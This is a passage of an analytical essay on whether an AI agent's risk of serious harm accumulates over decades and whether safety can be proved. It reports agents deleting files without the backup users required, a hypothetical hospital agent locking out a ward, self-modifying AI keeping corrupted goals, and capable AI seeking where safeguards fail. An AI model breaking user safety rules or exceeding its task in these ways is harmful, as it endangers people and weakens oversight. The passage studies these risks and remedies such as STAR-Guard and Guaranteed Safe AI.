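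Designers can make stopping safer by planning for it. When the hospital moves its patient records to new storage, the agent can copy them, check the copy, and only then switch over, so that doctors have a complete set even if the agent halts partway through. Database engineers have worked this way for decades, which is possible because they know the steps in advance. An agent that meets an unforeseen situation halfway through a task may improvise steps, and nobody will have planned a safe place to stop during them.

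## How small risks add up over long periods

A system that is very unlikely to fail this year can still be likely to fail at some point in the next thousand years. Step 3 of the argument relies on this, but whether that step follows from steps 1 and 2 depends on how the yearly risk of failure changes over time.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is the same every year. An agent with a yearly hazard of p gets through one year without a serious failure with probability 1 − p, and through n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Its cumulative risk over n years is therefore

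1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1% a year, the risk is about 3% over the hospital's thirty years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a millennium. The old hospital agent from the earlier comparison causes serious harm once every ten years on average, so it has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in thirty years.

When the cumulative risk is small, it is roughly the number of years, n, times the yearly hazard, p, so keeping it below a fixed limit for longer requires a proportionally lower hazard. If the hospital's board accepts a cumulative risk of at most 5%, it can tolerate a yearly hazard of about 0.17% for thirty years, but only 0.05% for a century and 0.005% for a millennium.

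Multiplying the yearly chances of survival is valid even if the years are not independent, because each year's hazard is conditional on survival until then. The assumption that the hazard stays the same is doubtful, however. If it is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the cumulative risk after n years is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), which can grow very differently than it would under a constant hazard.

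### When failure is certain

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, consider an agent that repeatedly has the opportunity to break a safety rule. Let hₖ be the chance that it breaks the rule on occasion k, given everything that has happened so far, and suppose hₖ is at least εₖ on every history in which the agent has not yet broken the rule. They prove that if the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is infinite, the agent will eventually break the rule with probability one.

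The chance of still being safe after occasion k is at most (1 − εₖ) times the chance of being safe before it. After n occasions, it is therefore at most (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e^(−(ε₁ + … + εₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. The proof does not assume that failures are independent, so they can be correlated in any way as long as the lower limits εₖ hold.

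A hazard that is always above zero does not guarantee that an agent will eventually fail. Shen and colleagues give the example of hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 and leave the agent with about a 29% chance of never failing. An agent could also reach a state in which it can no longer fail. Shen and colleagues describe their result as "not a theorem that every stochastic agent must eventually violate safety".

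By the same reasoning, if the hazard on occasion k is at most uₖ on every safe history, the cumulative risk cannot exceed u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …. Justifying a small total for this sum would guarantee that the cumulative risk stays small over any length of time.

The table compares three agents. The first has a constant yearly hazard of 0.1%. The other two start with a yearly hazard of 1%, which falls as people find and fix faults. In year k, the second agent's hazard is 1% divided by k, and the third's is 1% divided by k².

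| Hazard in year k | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%/k | 3.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1%/k² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The agent whose hazard in year k is 1%/k is certain to fail eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But its cumulative risk would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years to reach 50%, and the universe is less than 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so the certainty of eventual harm has no practical importance. Over the hospital's thirty years, this agent is the riskiest of the three, so the long-run limit is a poor guide to the board's choice.

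No one can tell from a finite record which kind of sequence an agent has. Two agents could have identical hazards for a thousand years and then diverge, one towards certain failure and the other towards a total risk of 2%. Anyone who claims that harm is certain must therefore explain why the hazard has to stay high, for example because some mechanism keeps producing failures, and anyone who denies this for all time must explain why the hazard has to fall fast enough.

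Steps 1 and 2 don't supply either, because they establish at most that the hazard stays above zero. Under Heaps' law, new kinds of event become rarer over time, but too slowly for their total to be finite, so the certain-harm claim would be true if a fixed share of them did serious harm. But that share could fall if designers or agents get better at handling what they have never met.

The condition that the lower limit holds on *every* safe history is also demanding. Suppose the hospital's agent is equally likely to be sound, with no hazard, or to have a hidden flaw that gives it a hazard of 1% a year. The hospital can't tell which. Its best estimate of the hazard is 0.5% in the first year, but after a century without failure the estimate falls to about 0.27%, because flawed agents are less likely to last that long. The total risk levels off at 50%. A falling hazard can therefore mean that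 the survivors were safer all along, even though no agent has improved.

### A billion self-modifications

An AI that rewrites itself might do so far more often than once a year. Yudkowsky worried that if each of a billion self-modifications had a separate chance of corrupting the AI's goals, corruption would be nearly certain. In a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, he added that people who settled for a design they gave a 40% chance of working would never examine it closely enough to see that their chance of disaster was nearly 100% rather than 60%.

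The cumulative risk depends heavily on the chance of corruption per modification. At one in 100 million, corruption is almost certain after a billion modifications. At one in a billion the cumulative risk is 63%, and at one in a trillion it is only 0.1%. So Yudkowsky's conclusion holds for any chance that an engineer could hope to confirm by ordinary testing, though not for every positive chance. The rigorous checks he hoped for would rest on the same axioms every time. If the axioms were wrong, everything might fail, but the designers would take that risk once instead of a billion times.

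One commenter objected that people could build a half-finished intelligent agent that corrected its own errors as it grew smarter and learned more about its intended purpose, so small failures would not accumulate. Another commenter replied that this depends on what the corrections lead towards. Errors that make a system a worse planner may well get corrected, because a good planner benefits from planning well. But a system that has drifted from one goal to another has no obvious reason to drift back. Learning what its makers intended, like learning the mass of the Moon, need not change what the system tries to do.

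The objector answered that an intelligent agent's efforts to improve itself are not random. That is fair, but an agent could deliberately preserve the wrong goal. The objection does defeat the claim that any messy system is bound to fail, because errors stop accumulating if something reliably finds and repairs them, but it leaves open what would do this. In the hospital, staff can reopen an account that the agent closed by mistake, even if the agent disagrees that it was a mistake.

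In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post about a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed another way to stop failures from accumulating. He suggested using a *martingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. He argued that if every step towards failure were balanced in probability by a step away from it, the total risk could stay low over extremely long periods even though each step was random.

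Benja Fallenstein, another participant, worked out how this could be true. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things are going, where 0 means catastrophe and X stays at 0 once it gets there. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected value of X at any later time is at least its present value. Because X is never more than 1, its expected value can't be greater than the probability that it is above 0. Writing Xₜ for the value now and Xₛ for the value at a later time s,

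P(Xₛ > 0) ≥ E(Xₛ) ≥ Xₜ.

So if X is 0.99 today, the chance that catastrophe never happens is at least 99%, however long the process runs. (Strictly speaking, a quantity that is expected to stay level or rise is a *submartingale*.)

For example, a gambler holds 99 of the 100 chips on a table and bets one at a time on a fair coin until somebody has them all. The gambler may lose a chip on any toss, but the chance of ever going broke is exactly 1%. This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' theorem because the danger doesn't persist on every safe history. Most games end with the gambler holding every chip, and the risk of ruin ends when the betting stops.

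Fallenstein doubted that this solved anything, since it mostly restates the wish for a positive chance of never failing. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggests a rule. An AI would refuse any action that raised the expected total risk, so it could accept a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. It would need probabilities that people had reason to think were accurate.

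A participant who was working on the proofs asked where those probabilities would come from. The participant argued that statistical testing could supply them only if future cases came from the same mix as past ones, because otherwise every change of context would break the guarantee. Someone else pointed out that some statistical tests don't need that assumption. Such tests still need some other link between past and future. The hospital's agent shows why the first objection is serious. Before it closed the epidemic ward's accounts, it would have calculated that doing so made things slightly safer, and Steinhardt's rule would have approved the action. The mathematics guarantees safety if X really is expected to hold steady, but people may be wrong about that in an unforeseen situation.

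### Whether an agent's hazard rises or falls

Researchers have records of AI agents doing single tasks, but nobody has thirty years of records from one. Researchers usually start with METR's data on how often agents succeed at tasks that take people from seconds to many hours.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need to do it. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. As a possible explanation, Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

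If an agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant throughout a task, the longest tasks it completes 99% of the time are only about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. For a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time, which is METR's recent figure, that would be about 23 minutes.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a *Weibull curve* to METR's data. In this curve, the hazard falls as the task goes on if a number k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k had hardly changed.

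For a given 50% horizon, an agent with a falling hazard is more likely to complete long tasks than one with a constant hazard, but less likely to complete short ones. With k at 0.6, it has about a 6% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. But its 99% horizon is much shorter than under a constant hazard. For the 27-hour model, it would be less than a minute and a half. Ord also noted that METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. He concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain", which makes it very difficult to extrapolate to a risk of one in a thousand.

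Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the hazard within a task falls at all. As with the sound and flawed hospital agents, if some tasks are harder than others but the hazard within each task is constant, the combined curve will still look like a falling hazard, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR fits, if it slopes gently enough, is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, so measuring the same curve better would not settle the question.

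Running an agent several times on the same task helps show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If the runs nearly always agree, the tasks must differ a lot, and those differences can explain more of the apparent fall in hazard. In METR's data, the runs all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they had been independent. Zhao accounted for this agreement and found no evidence of falling hazards. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer release, and no leading model there showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

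Even this analysis assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which a model took numbers from two lists and used each result in the next step. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model did even worse on the first half when Zhao doubled the length. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The same steps were harder in a longer task, so success rates on whole tasks can't distinguish a hazard that rises during the task from one that is higher from the start.

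Zhao tested two open models on artificial problems and doesn't claim that agents behave the same way on real work. When Zhao supplied the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a fresh task, the error rate fell back to the level of a short task. If the same is true of real work, people could keep an agent's hazard down by dividing a long job into parts and checking the result of each part before the agent continues.

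Mittal (2026) reports in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that an AI agent's risk of error per step rises during a run. Across nine models and more than 10,000 attempts at four kinds of synthetic task, agents in long runs got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. The models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

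The fall in accuracy from 58% to 44% is better evidence that errors persist than that the hazard is rising. The hazard is the chance of a *first* failure, but Mittal's averages include steps that agents took after they had already made an error. If an agent builds on an error, its later steps will be wrong too, so accuracy will fall during the run even if the chance of a first error never changes.

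### Recovering from errors

Whether errors persist may matter more than how often they occur. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a simple model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error. After an error, it has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly until it recovers. If it cannot recover, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that rises to about 60%.

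Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the model shows only that recovery can matter a great deal, not that it matters most. With the same numbers, halving the rate of new errors helps about as much as doubling the rate of recovery. Recovery at a fixed rate also doesn't make the agent safe for ever. The hazard settles just below 0.5% per step, which leaves about a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For the certainty theorem not to apply, the agent would have to keep getting better at avoiding or repairing errors.

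Wang and colleagues used an AI model to review the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No response fully removed an error. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and changed its next action without correcting the false assumption behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

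But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and most runs in which an agent repaired an error would have succeeded. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines only successful runs, on 36 tasks, and finds that in 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the agent was trained, the agent had hit an error and repaired it. Neither study measures the chance of recovery used in the model. To estimate that, researchers would have to collect errors from all runs and count how many the agents repaired.

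There is better evidence that errors make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong answers into its history. They also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that gap may exist because edits fail more often on hard problems. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which draws on 2,518 agent runs, likewise describes long-run failures in which one early error compounds across many later steps.

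Agents are much better at repairing errors when something alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most eventually recovered when the software rejected an action or something visibly went wrong, though often only after many attempts. They did worse when nothing prompted them, and tended to leave out the last steps of a long job. This is worrying for the hospital because closing the epidemic ward's accounts would produce no error message, and the operation would appear to the agent to have worked.

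### Forgotten safety instructions

Shen and colleagues tested this kind of silent failure. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to delete a file of experimental data but to back it up first. The two then exchange 84 harmless messages on topics such as Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, but doesn't mention the backup again.

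The researchers wrote 103 such scenarios, covering email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each had four versions, with a long or short conversation in between and with or without a reminder of the rule at the end. They ran every version five times on each of seven models. They counted a failure as forgetting only if the agent completed the task safely after the long conversation with the reminder, but unsafely in the matching run without it.

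GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5% of 515 matched pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), and the other models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. After a short conversation with no reminder, GPT-5.5 broke the rule only 1% of the time, so it evidently understood that the rule still applied even when the user didn't repeat it. The long conversation made the difference, even though it was only about 6,000 tokens.

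Chen's experiments on compaction showed a similar failure, but those violations occurred when a summary had left out the rule. Shen and colleagues' agents failed to apply the rule even though they still had the full conversation that contained it, so keeping a rule in the context is not always enough.

The 11.5% violation rate is an average over scenarios, and an agent might fail nearly always in some and never in others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent handling twenty such requests would have a 91% chance of at least one violation, as it would if every request carried a fresh 11.5% chance. Nor can an average establish what the certainty theorem needs, which is a lower limit on the hazard along every safe history. Shen and colleagues accept that the conclusion need not follow if someone clears the context or repeats the rules, and that longer conversations can raise the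 hazard but don't always do so.

The proposed remedy, STAR-Guard, has two parts. When a user states a safety rule, a language model stores it along with the actions it applies to, and the software adds the rule to any later request that matches. A separate program then checks every action before it takes effect. If the agent tries to delete a file without making a required backup, this program makes the backup first, or blocks the deletion if it can't. It checks actions using fixed rules and does not rely on a language model's judgement.

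With both parts in place, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely after a long conversation without a reminder rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. The remedy worked less well for weaker models. Qwen3.5-4B still broke rules in 1.9% of runs, down from 31.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B broke them in 7.2%, down from 25.0%.

This fairly simple addition brings a large improvement, and it directly limits how risk accumulates because the check applies every time. The check depends on the language model recognising the rule, storing it correctly and matching it to the right request. The test also suited the remedy, since every scenario had a rule that the agent must do one thing before another. Even a test with no violations can miss a failure rate that matters over time. If the runs were independent, an agent that broke the rule once in every 500 tasks would complete 515 tasks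 without a violation about a third of the time, but would have an 86% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 tasks. In the hospital, STAR-Guard could enforce an instruction to leave the epidemic ward alone only if somebody had thought to give that instruction.

### Why failing a task is not the same as doing harm

Most of the evidence about agents' hazards concerns failure at a task, whereas step 3 is about serious harm. An agent that gives up on a programming problem has usually harmed nobody. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched any shared or outside system.

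An agent can also cause harm while completing its task. After the long conversation without a reminder, GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of its tasks, and all of its violations occurred in those completed tasks. Someone who measured only the completion rate would have counted every harmful run as a success and seen only the harmless failures as a problem. Similarly, the hospital's agent did exactly what its task required when it closed the epidemic ward's accounts.

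A change that makes agents more reliable can also make them more dangerous, because an agent that fails early may never reach the step at which it could do damage. When Shen and colleagues replaced the long conversation given to Qwen3.5-4B with a summary written for the task at hand, the share of tasks the model completed rose from about 78% to 92%, but the share it completed unsafely also rose, from 31.1% to 35.3%.

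So whether the hazard in METR's data rises or falls would not show whether disaster is coming or agents become safer as they go on. Those curves also cover one task at a time, while thirty years of operation would include many tasks. A hazard that rises during one task may drop when the next one starts, as it did when Zhao supplied a correct value halfway through, or it may carry over if the agent keeps notes that contain its mistakes.

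Settling step 3 for the hospital's agent would require knowing how its chance of causing serious harm changes from year to year. Repairs after near misses should lower that chance. New models, wider duties and more tasks could raise it again, unless the hospital limits the agent's total exposure. If the repairs only keep pace with these changes, the yearly chance of serious harm stays roughly constant, and the cumulative risk keeps growing as in the first row of the table.

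## What proofs say about guaranteeing safety

Nobody can wait thirty years to see how the hospital's agent turns out, so a guarantee has to rest on something available sooner. Mathematical proof would be the strongest basis. Several papers argue that proof is impossible for advanced AI, which would establish step 4 of the argument directly, without any forecast about new situations or rates of failure. How much they establish depends on what someone is trying to prove:

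- *A guarantee for every possible program* would be a single procedure that can examine any program at all and correctly determine whether it is safe.
- *A guarantee for one given program* is a proof about particular code, for example that the hospital's agent never sends the command to delete an account, whatever input it receives.
- *A guarantee for one program in a modelled world* covers consequences as well as commands. An example is a proof that the agent never locks a nurse out of a medicine cabinet, given a mathematical description of the hospital.

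Each of these can hold forever or for a limited time. The hospital's board needs a guarantee that covers one agent in a real hospital for thirty years, but the best-known impossibility theorems are about every possible program running for an unlimited time.

### What no procedure can check

In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

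*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on a program's output for each input, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a command to delete an account" is both, while "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not semantic.

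The proof is short. Suppose that a procedure could decide which programs are safe, and that a program which runs for ever without any output counts as safe. Take any program M, any input w, and some program B that is unsafe. Now write a new program that runs M on w, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like B. If M never stops on w, the new program never reaches B, so it is safe. If M does stop, the new program behaves like B, so it is unsafe. Checking the new program's safety would therefore reveal whether M stops on w, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every M and w. (If the silent program counts as unsafe, the proof works with a safe program in place of B.)

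Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the same construction to argue that people could never contain an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Their new program runs M and then follows an explicit instruction to harm people. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as the program's input. They conclude that no control strategy can contain the machine, meaning stop it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise.

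*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. This objection seems to me to refute the claim that Rice's theorem makes AI safety impossible. CSER also suggests that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That is harder now that agents write and run new code all day, and the hospital's agent would have to install other companies' updates. Its designers could still limit how long each program runs and what it can access.

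Alfonseca and colleagues also set a very strict standard for containment, because their control strategy has to allow everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. A controller that blocks any action it can't prove harmless would fail this standard but still protect people. Their theorem shows that a perfectly safe controller for such a machine must sometimes block harmless actions. The hospital would need to know how much useful work it would lose as a result.

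A time limit changes the problem even more, because a program can read only a finite amount of input in a fixed number of steps. In principle, someone could run the program for that many steps on every possible input and see what it does. This procedure could check thirty years of operation for any program, but it would usually take far longer than the age of the universe.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of impossibility theorems and concludes that the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. These limits also apply to guarantees that allow some risk. By the same proof, no procedure can decide for every program whether its risk over unlimited time is below one in a thousand. Designers can avoid this limit because they choose which program to build, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program.

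A few individual programs cannot be proved safe even if they are. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and wipes the hospital's records if it finds one. It is safe if the axioms are consistent, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. Nobody would write such a program by accident, because making a program unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, as CSER points out.

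### Whether safety survives self-modification

A proof that one version of an agent is safe may not hold for the next version. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to this problem. AGI usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but the paper defines it as a system that can carry out any computation and modify itself in an open-ended way.

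In his model, an update rule Φ turns each program x into a successor, Φ(x). He considers the set

PRESERVE = {x : x is safe if and only if Φ(x) is safe},

which contains every program that is safe both before and after the update, or unsafe both before and after. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to this set, provided that three conditions hold:

- A successor's behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour, and not on the details of its code.
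- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, belonging to PRESERVE is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that even when people already know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. An update rule that makes every program unsafe meets all three conditions, yet if a program is known to be safe, the answer is always that its successor will not be. PRESERVE is undecidable under this rule only because nobody can always tell which programs were safe to begin with, and his conclusion assumes that people already know this. His own example has the same flaw. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes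 it answer at most one, so no successor is ever safe.

Some update rules make it undecidable whether a safe program will still be safe after it modifies itself. Suppose that safe programs answer "yes" or "no" to every question on an endless numbered list, and that the update makes the new version hang on the first question the old version would have answered "no" and on every later one. The new version is safe only if the old one always answers "yes", and no algorithm can decide that for every safe program. But designers do not have to adopt a rule like this.

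Gumbau Mezquita concludes from his theorem that a system can't be both general and certifiably safe. He argues that an algorithm can certify in advance that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing the function it computes, and that such a system is by definition no longer general. The argument depends mostly on this definition of generality, which gives strange results. A program that rewrites itself every midnight to print the new date never stops changing, but it isn't general in any ordinary sense, and it's easy to prove that it will never print a password. An AI with frozen weights would count as narrow even if it could do every human job.

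If the hospital agent's weights stay fixed and it learns only by keeping notes, it computes the same function of its notes and instructions for thirty years, so it counts as unchanging. Its behaviour could still get worse as the notes accumulate, as happened to the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested. In the same way, a programmer can redescribe any self-modifying program as a fixed program that reads its changeable code from memory. Whether a system is "still evolving" in Gumbau Mezquita's sense therefore depends partly on how someone describes it.

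Gumbau Mezquita is more convincing when he says that somebody has to check each new version against a fixed standard of safety, and that a system which doesn't wait for the result will act unchecked in the meantime. A hospital using such a system could keep the old version running while engineers check the new one. It could also require, before any update takes effect, a proof that the new version meets the standard and leaves the checking procedure unchanged. Every later version would then meet the standard too, however much the system changes, but the system would have to give up any improvement that it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates in some way can avoid his theorem, though it limits self-improvement, and he writes that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

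He overlooks the same possibility when he argues that only another AGI could adequately check an AGI, so that each supervisor needs its own supervisor, without end. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of ordinary code, which people can inspect themselves, can check a proof that took enormous intelligence to write.

### Building systems that can be checked

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should stop trying to check arbitrary systems. They propose building systems only from a finite set of parts and operations that provably have the desired property. This still allows infinitely many systems.

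They also want every system to be certain to stop and give an answer. A neural network with a fixed number of layers meets this requirement because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If the input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but there are far too many to check in practice. A 125-character message takes up about 1,000 bits, which gives around 10³⁰¹ possible inputs.

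Their less demanding method is to filter the network's outputs. A *judge function* evaluates each input together with the network's output and accepts or rejects that output. The software replaces a rejected output with a default that the judge function accepts. Every output that leaves the system therefore meets the judge function's standard, whatever the network does, and nobody has to check all the inputs.

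Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only replaces one difficulty with another. He agrees that people can in principle check any one finite system, but argues that a system that modifies itself might turn into any other, so its guarantee would have to cover all finite systems. In 1950 the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking a single finite system can also be infeasible, citing chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

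The reply about the computation required is fair for exhaustive checking, but the filter examines only the outputs the network actually produces. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is irrelevant if designers restrict which systems the AI can turn into. They might let it rewrite the network any number of times but prevent it from changing the filter or the time limit.

The proposal's main weakness is that Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already written the judge function. At the hospital, the function would probably have accepted the command to close accounts after ninety idle days, because the testers had approved that policy. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, but an agent halfway through moving patient records may not have a safe default.

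Developers train today's AI rather than assembling it from proven parts, and there are proven limits to what training can guarantee. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept can behave identically throughout training. Good behaviour in training is therefore not enough to prove that an agent is honest, though the theorem leaves room for training that usually works and for methods that look inside the model.

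In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes much further and offers five "pillars of impossibility" for safe, highly capable AI. The paper's weakest assumption is in a theorem about how rare safe systems are, which supposes that exactly one behaviour is safe. A system that gives a yes-or-no response to ten yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible behaviours, so under this assumption fewer than one in 10³⁰⁸ would be safe. But the hospital's agent could do its job safely in many ways. For example, it could install two unrelated updates in either order.

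In another theorem, Yao claims that safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible systems, so a random search would essentially never find one. But in Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) fell below the chosen hazard limit. The proof sketch seems to establish only that the border between safe and unsafe systems has zero volume.

Yao's result on the difficulty of checking is more useful. It implies that if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can quickly confirm safety in every case. Yao defends this focus on the worst case by arguing that capable AI will search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that argument hard to dismiss. Yao's result gives designers a strong reason to build systems that are easy to check, and it does not show that building them is impossible.

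### Guaranteed Safe AI

A judge function that sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell whether closing an account will hurt anyone. That depends on the hospital. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a research programme that tries to bring the world into the proof. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers who worry about catastrophic risk. The programme has three components:

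- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

For the hospital, the specification might be that the chance of the agent locking staff out of urgently needed medicine stays below one in a thousand over a year. The world model would describe the wards, accounts, staff and machines. The verifier would check either the agent or each of its proposed actions. This would be a guarantee in the sense used here, because it allows some risk and states its assumptions.

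Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI needs this kind of theory as well as tests. They draw a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

A proof has a big advantage over testing because it can cover every situation in the world model, including combinations that no tester would try. But suppose the people who built the hospital's model assumed that nobody needs an account after ninety idle days. The verifier could produce a correct proof, and the agent would still lock the nurses out in year eleven. An unforeseen situation can make a proof irrelevant even if the proof contains no mistakes.

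Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The hospital's agent performs a million operations a year, or 30 million in thirty years. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each operation, the formula guarantees practically nothing. To guarantee a 95% chance of success, that chance, ε, would have to be below about one in 580 million. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as a possible disaster, when most would be harmless. But no proof inside the model can establish ε, so someone has to estimate how often reality will depart from the model, which is the problem Knight identified.

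Dalrymple and colleagues write that people should assume distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Their main answer is to make the world model cautious. Where nobody can predict what people will do, the model can include a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of it.

At the hospital, a cautious model might include the possibility that somebody will need any account at any time. An agent that permanently closed idle accounts would then fail verification, but one that suspended them and let staff restore them at once might pass. A proof can therefore cover situations that nobody listed, such as the epidemic ward.

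The main dispute is how far this method extends. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound model of this kind for human psychology, so that a verifier could rule out an AI that manipulates people. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way, no message is provably safe, but if it restricts their responses, it may leave out a harmful one. Hospital accounts are an easier case because the hospital can always restore one, whatever the reason somebody needs it.

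Some people think the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, as in the formula above, so that the guarantee gets weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating safety but may leave the guarantee too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to escape human control must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply may work for an AI that plots against people, although an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a guarantee has to cover them all. It does not work for accidents, such as the hospital's agent locking the medicine cabinets, because they can happen without an accurate model of the world.

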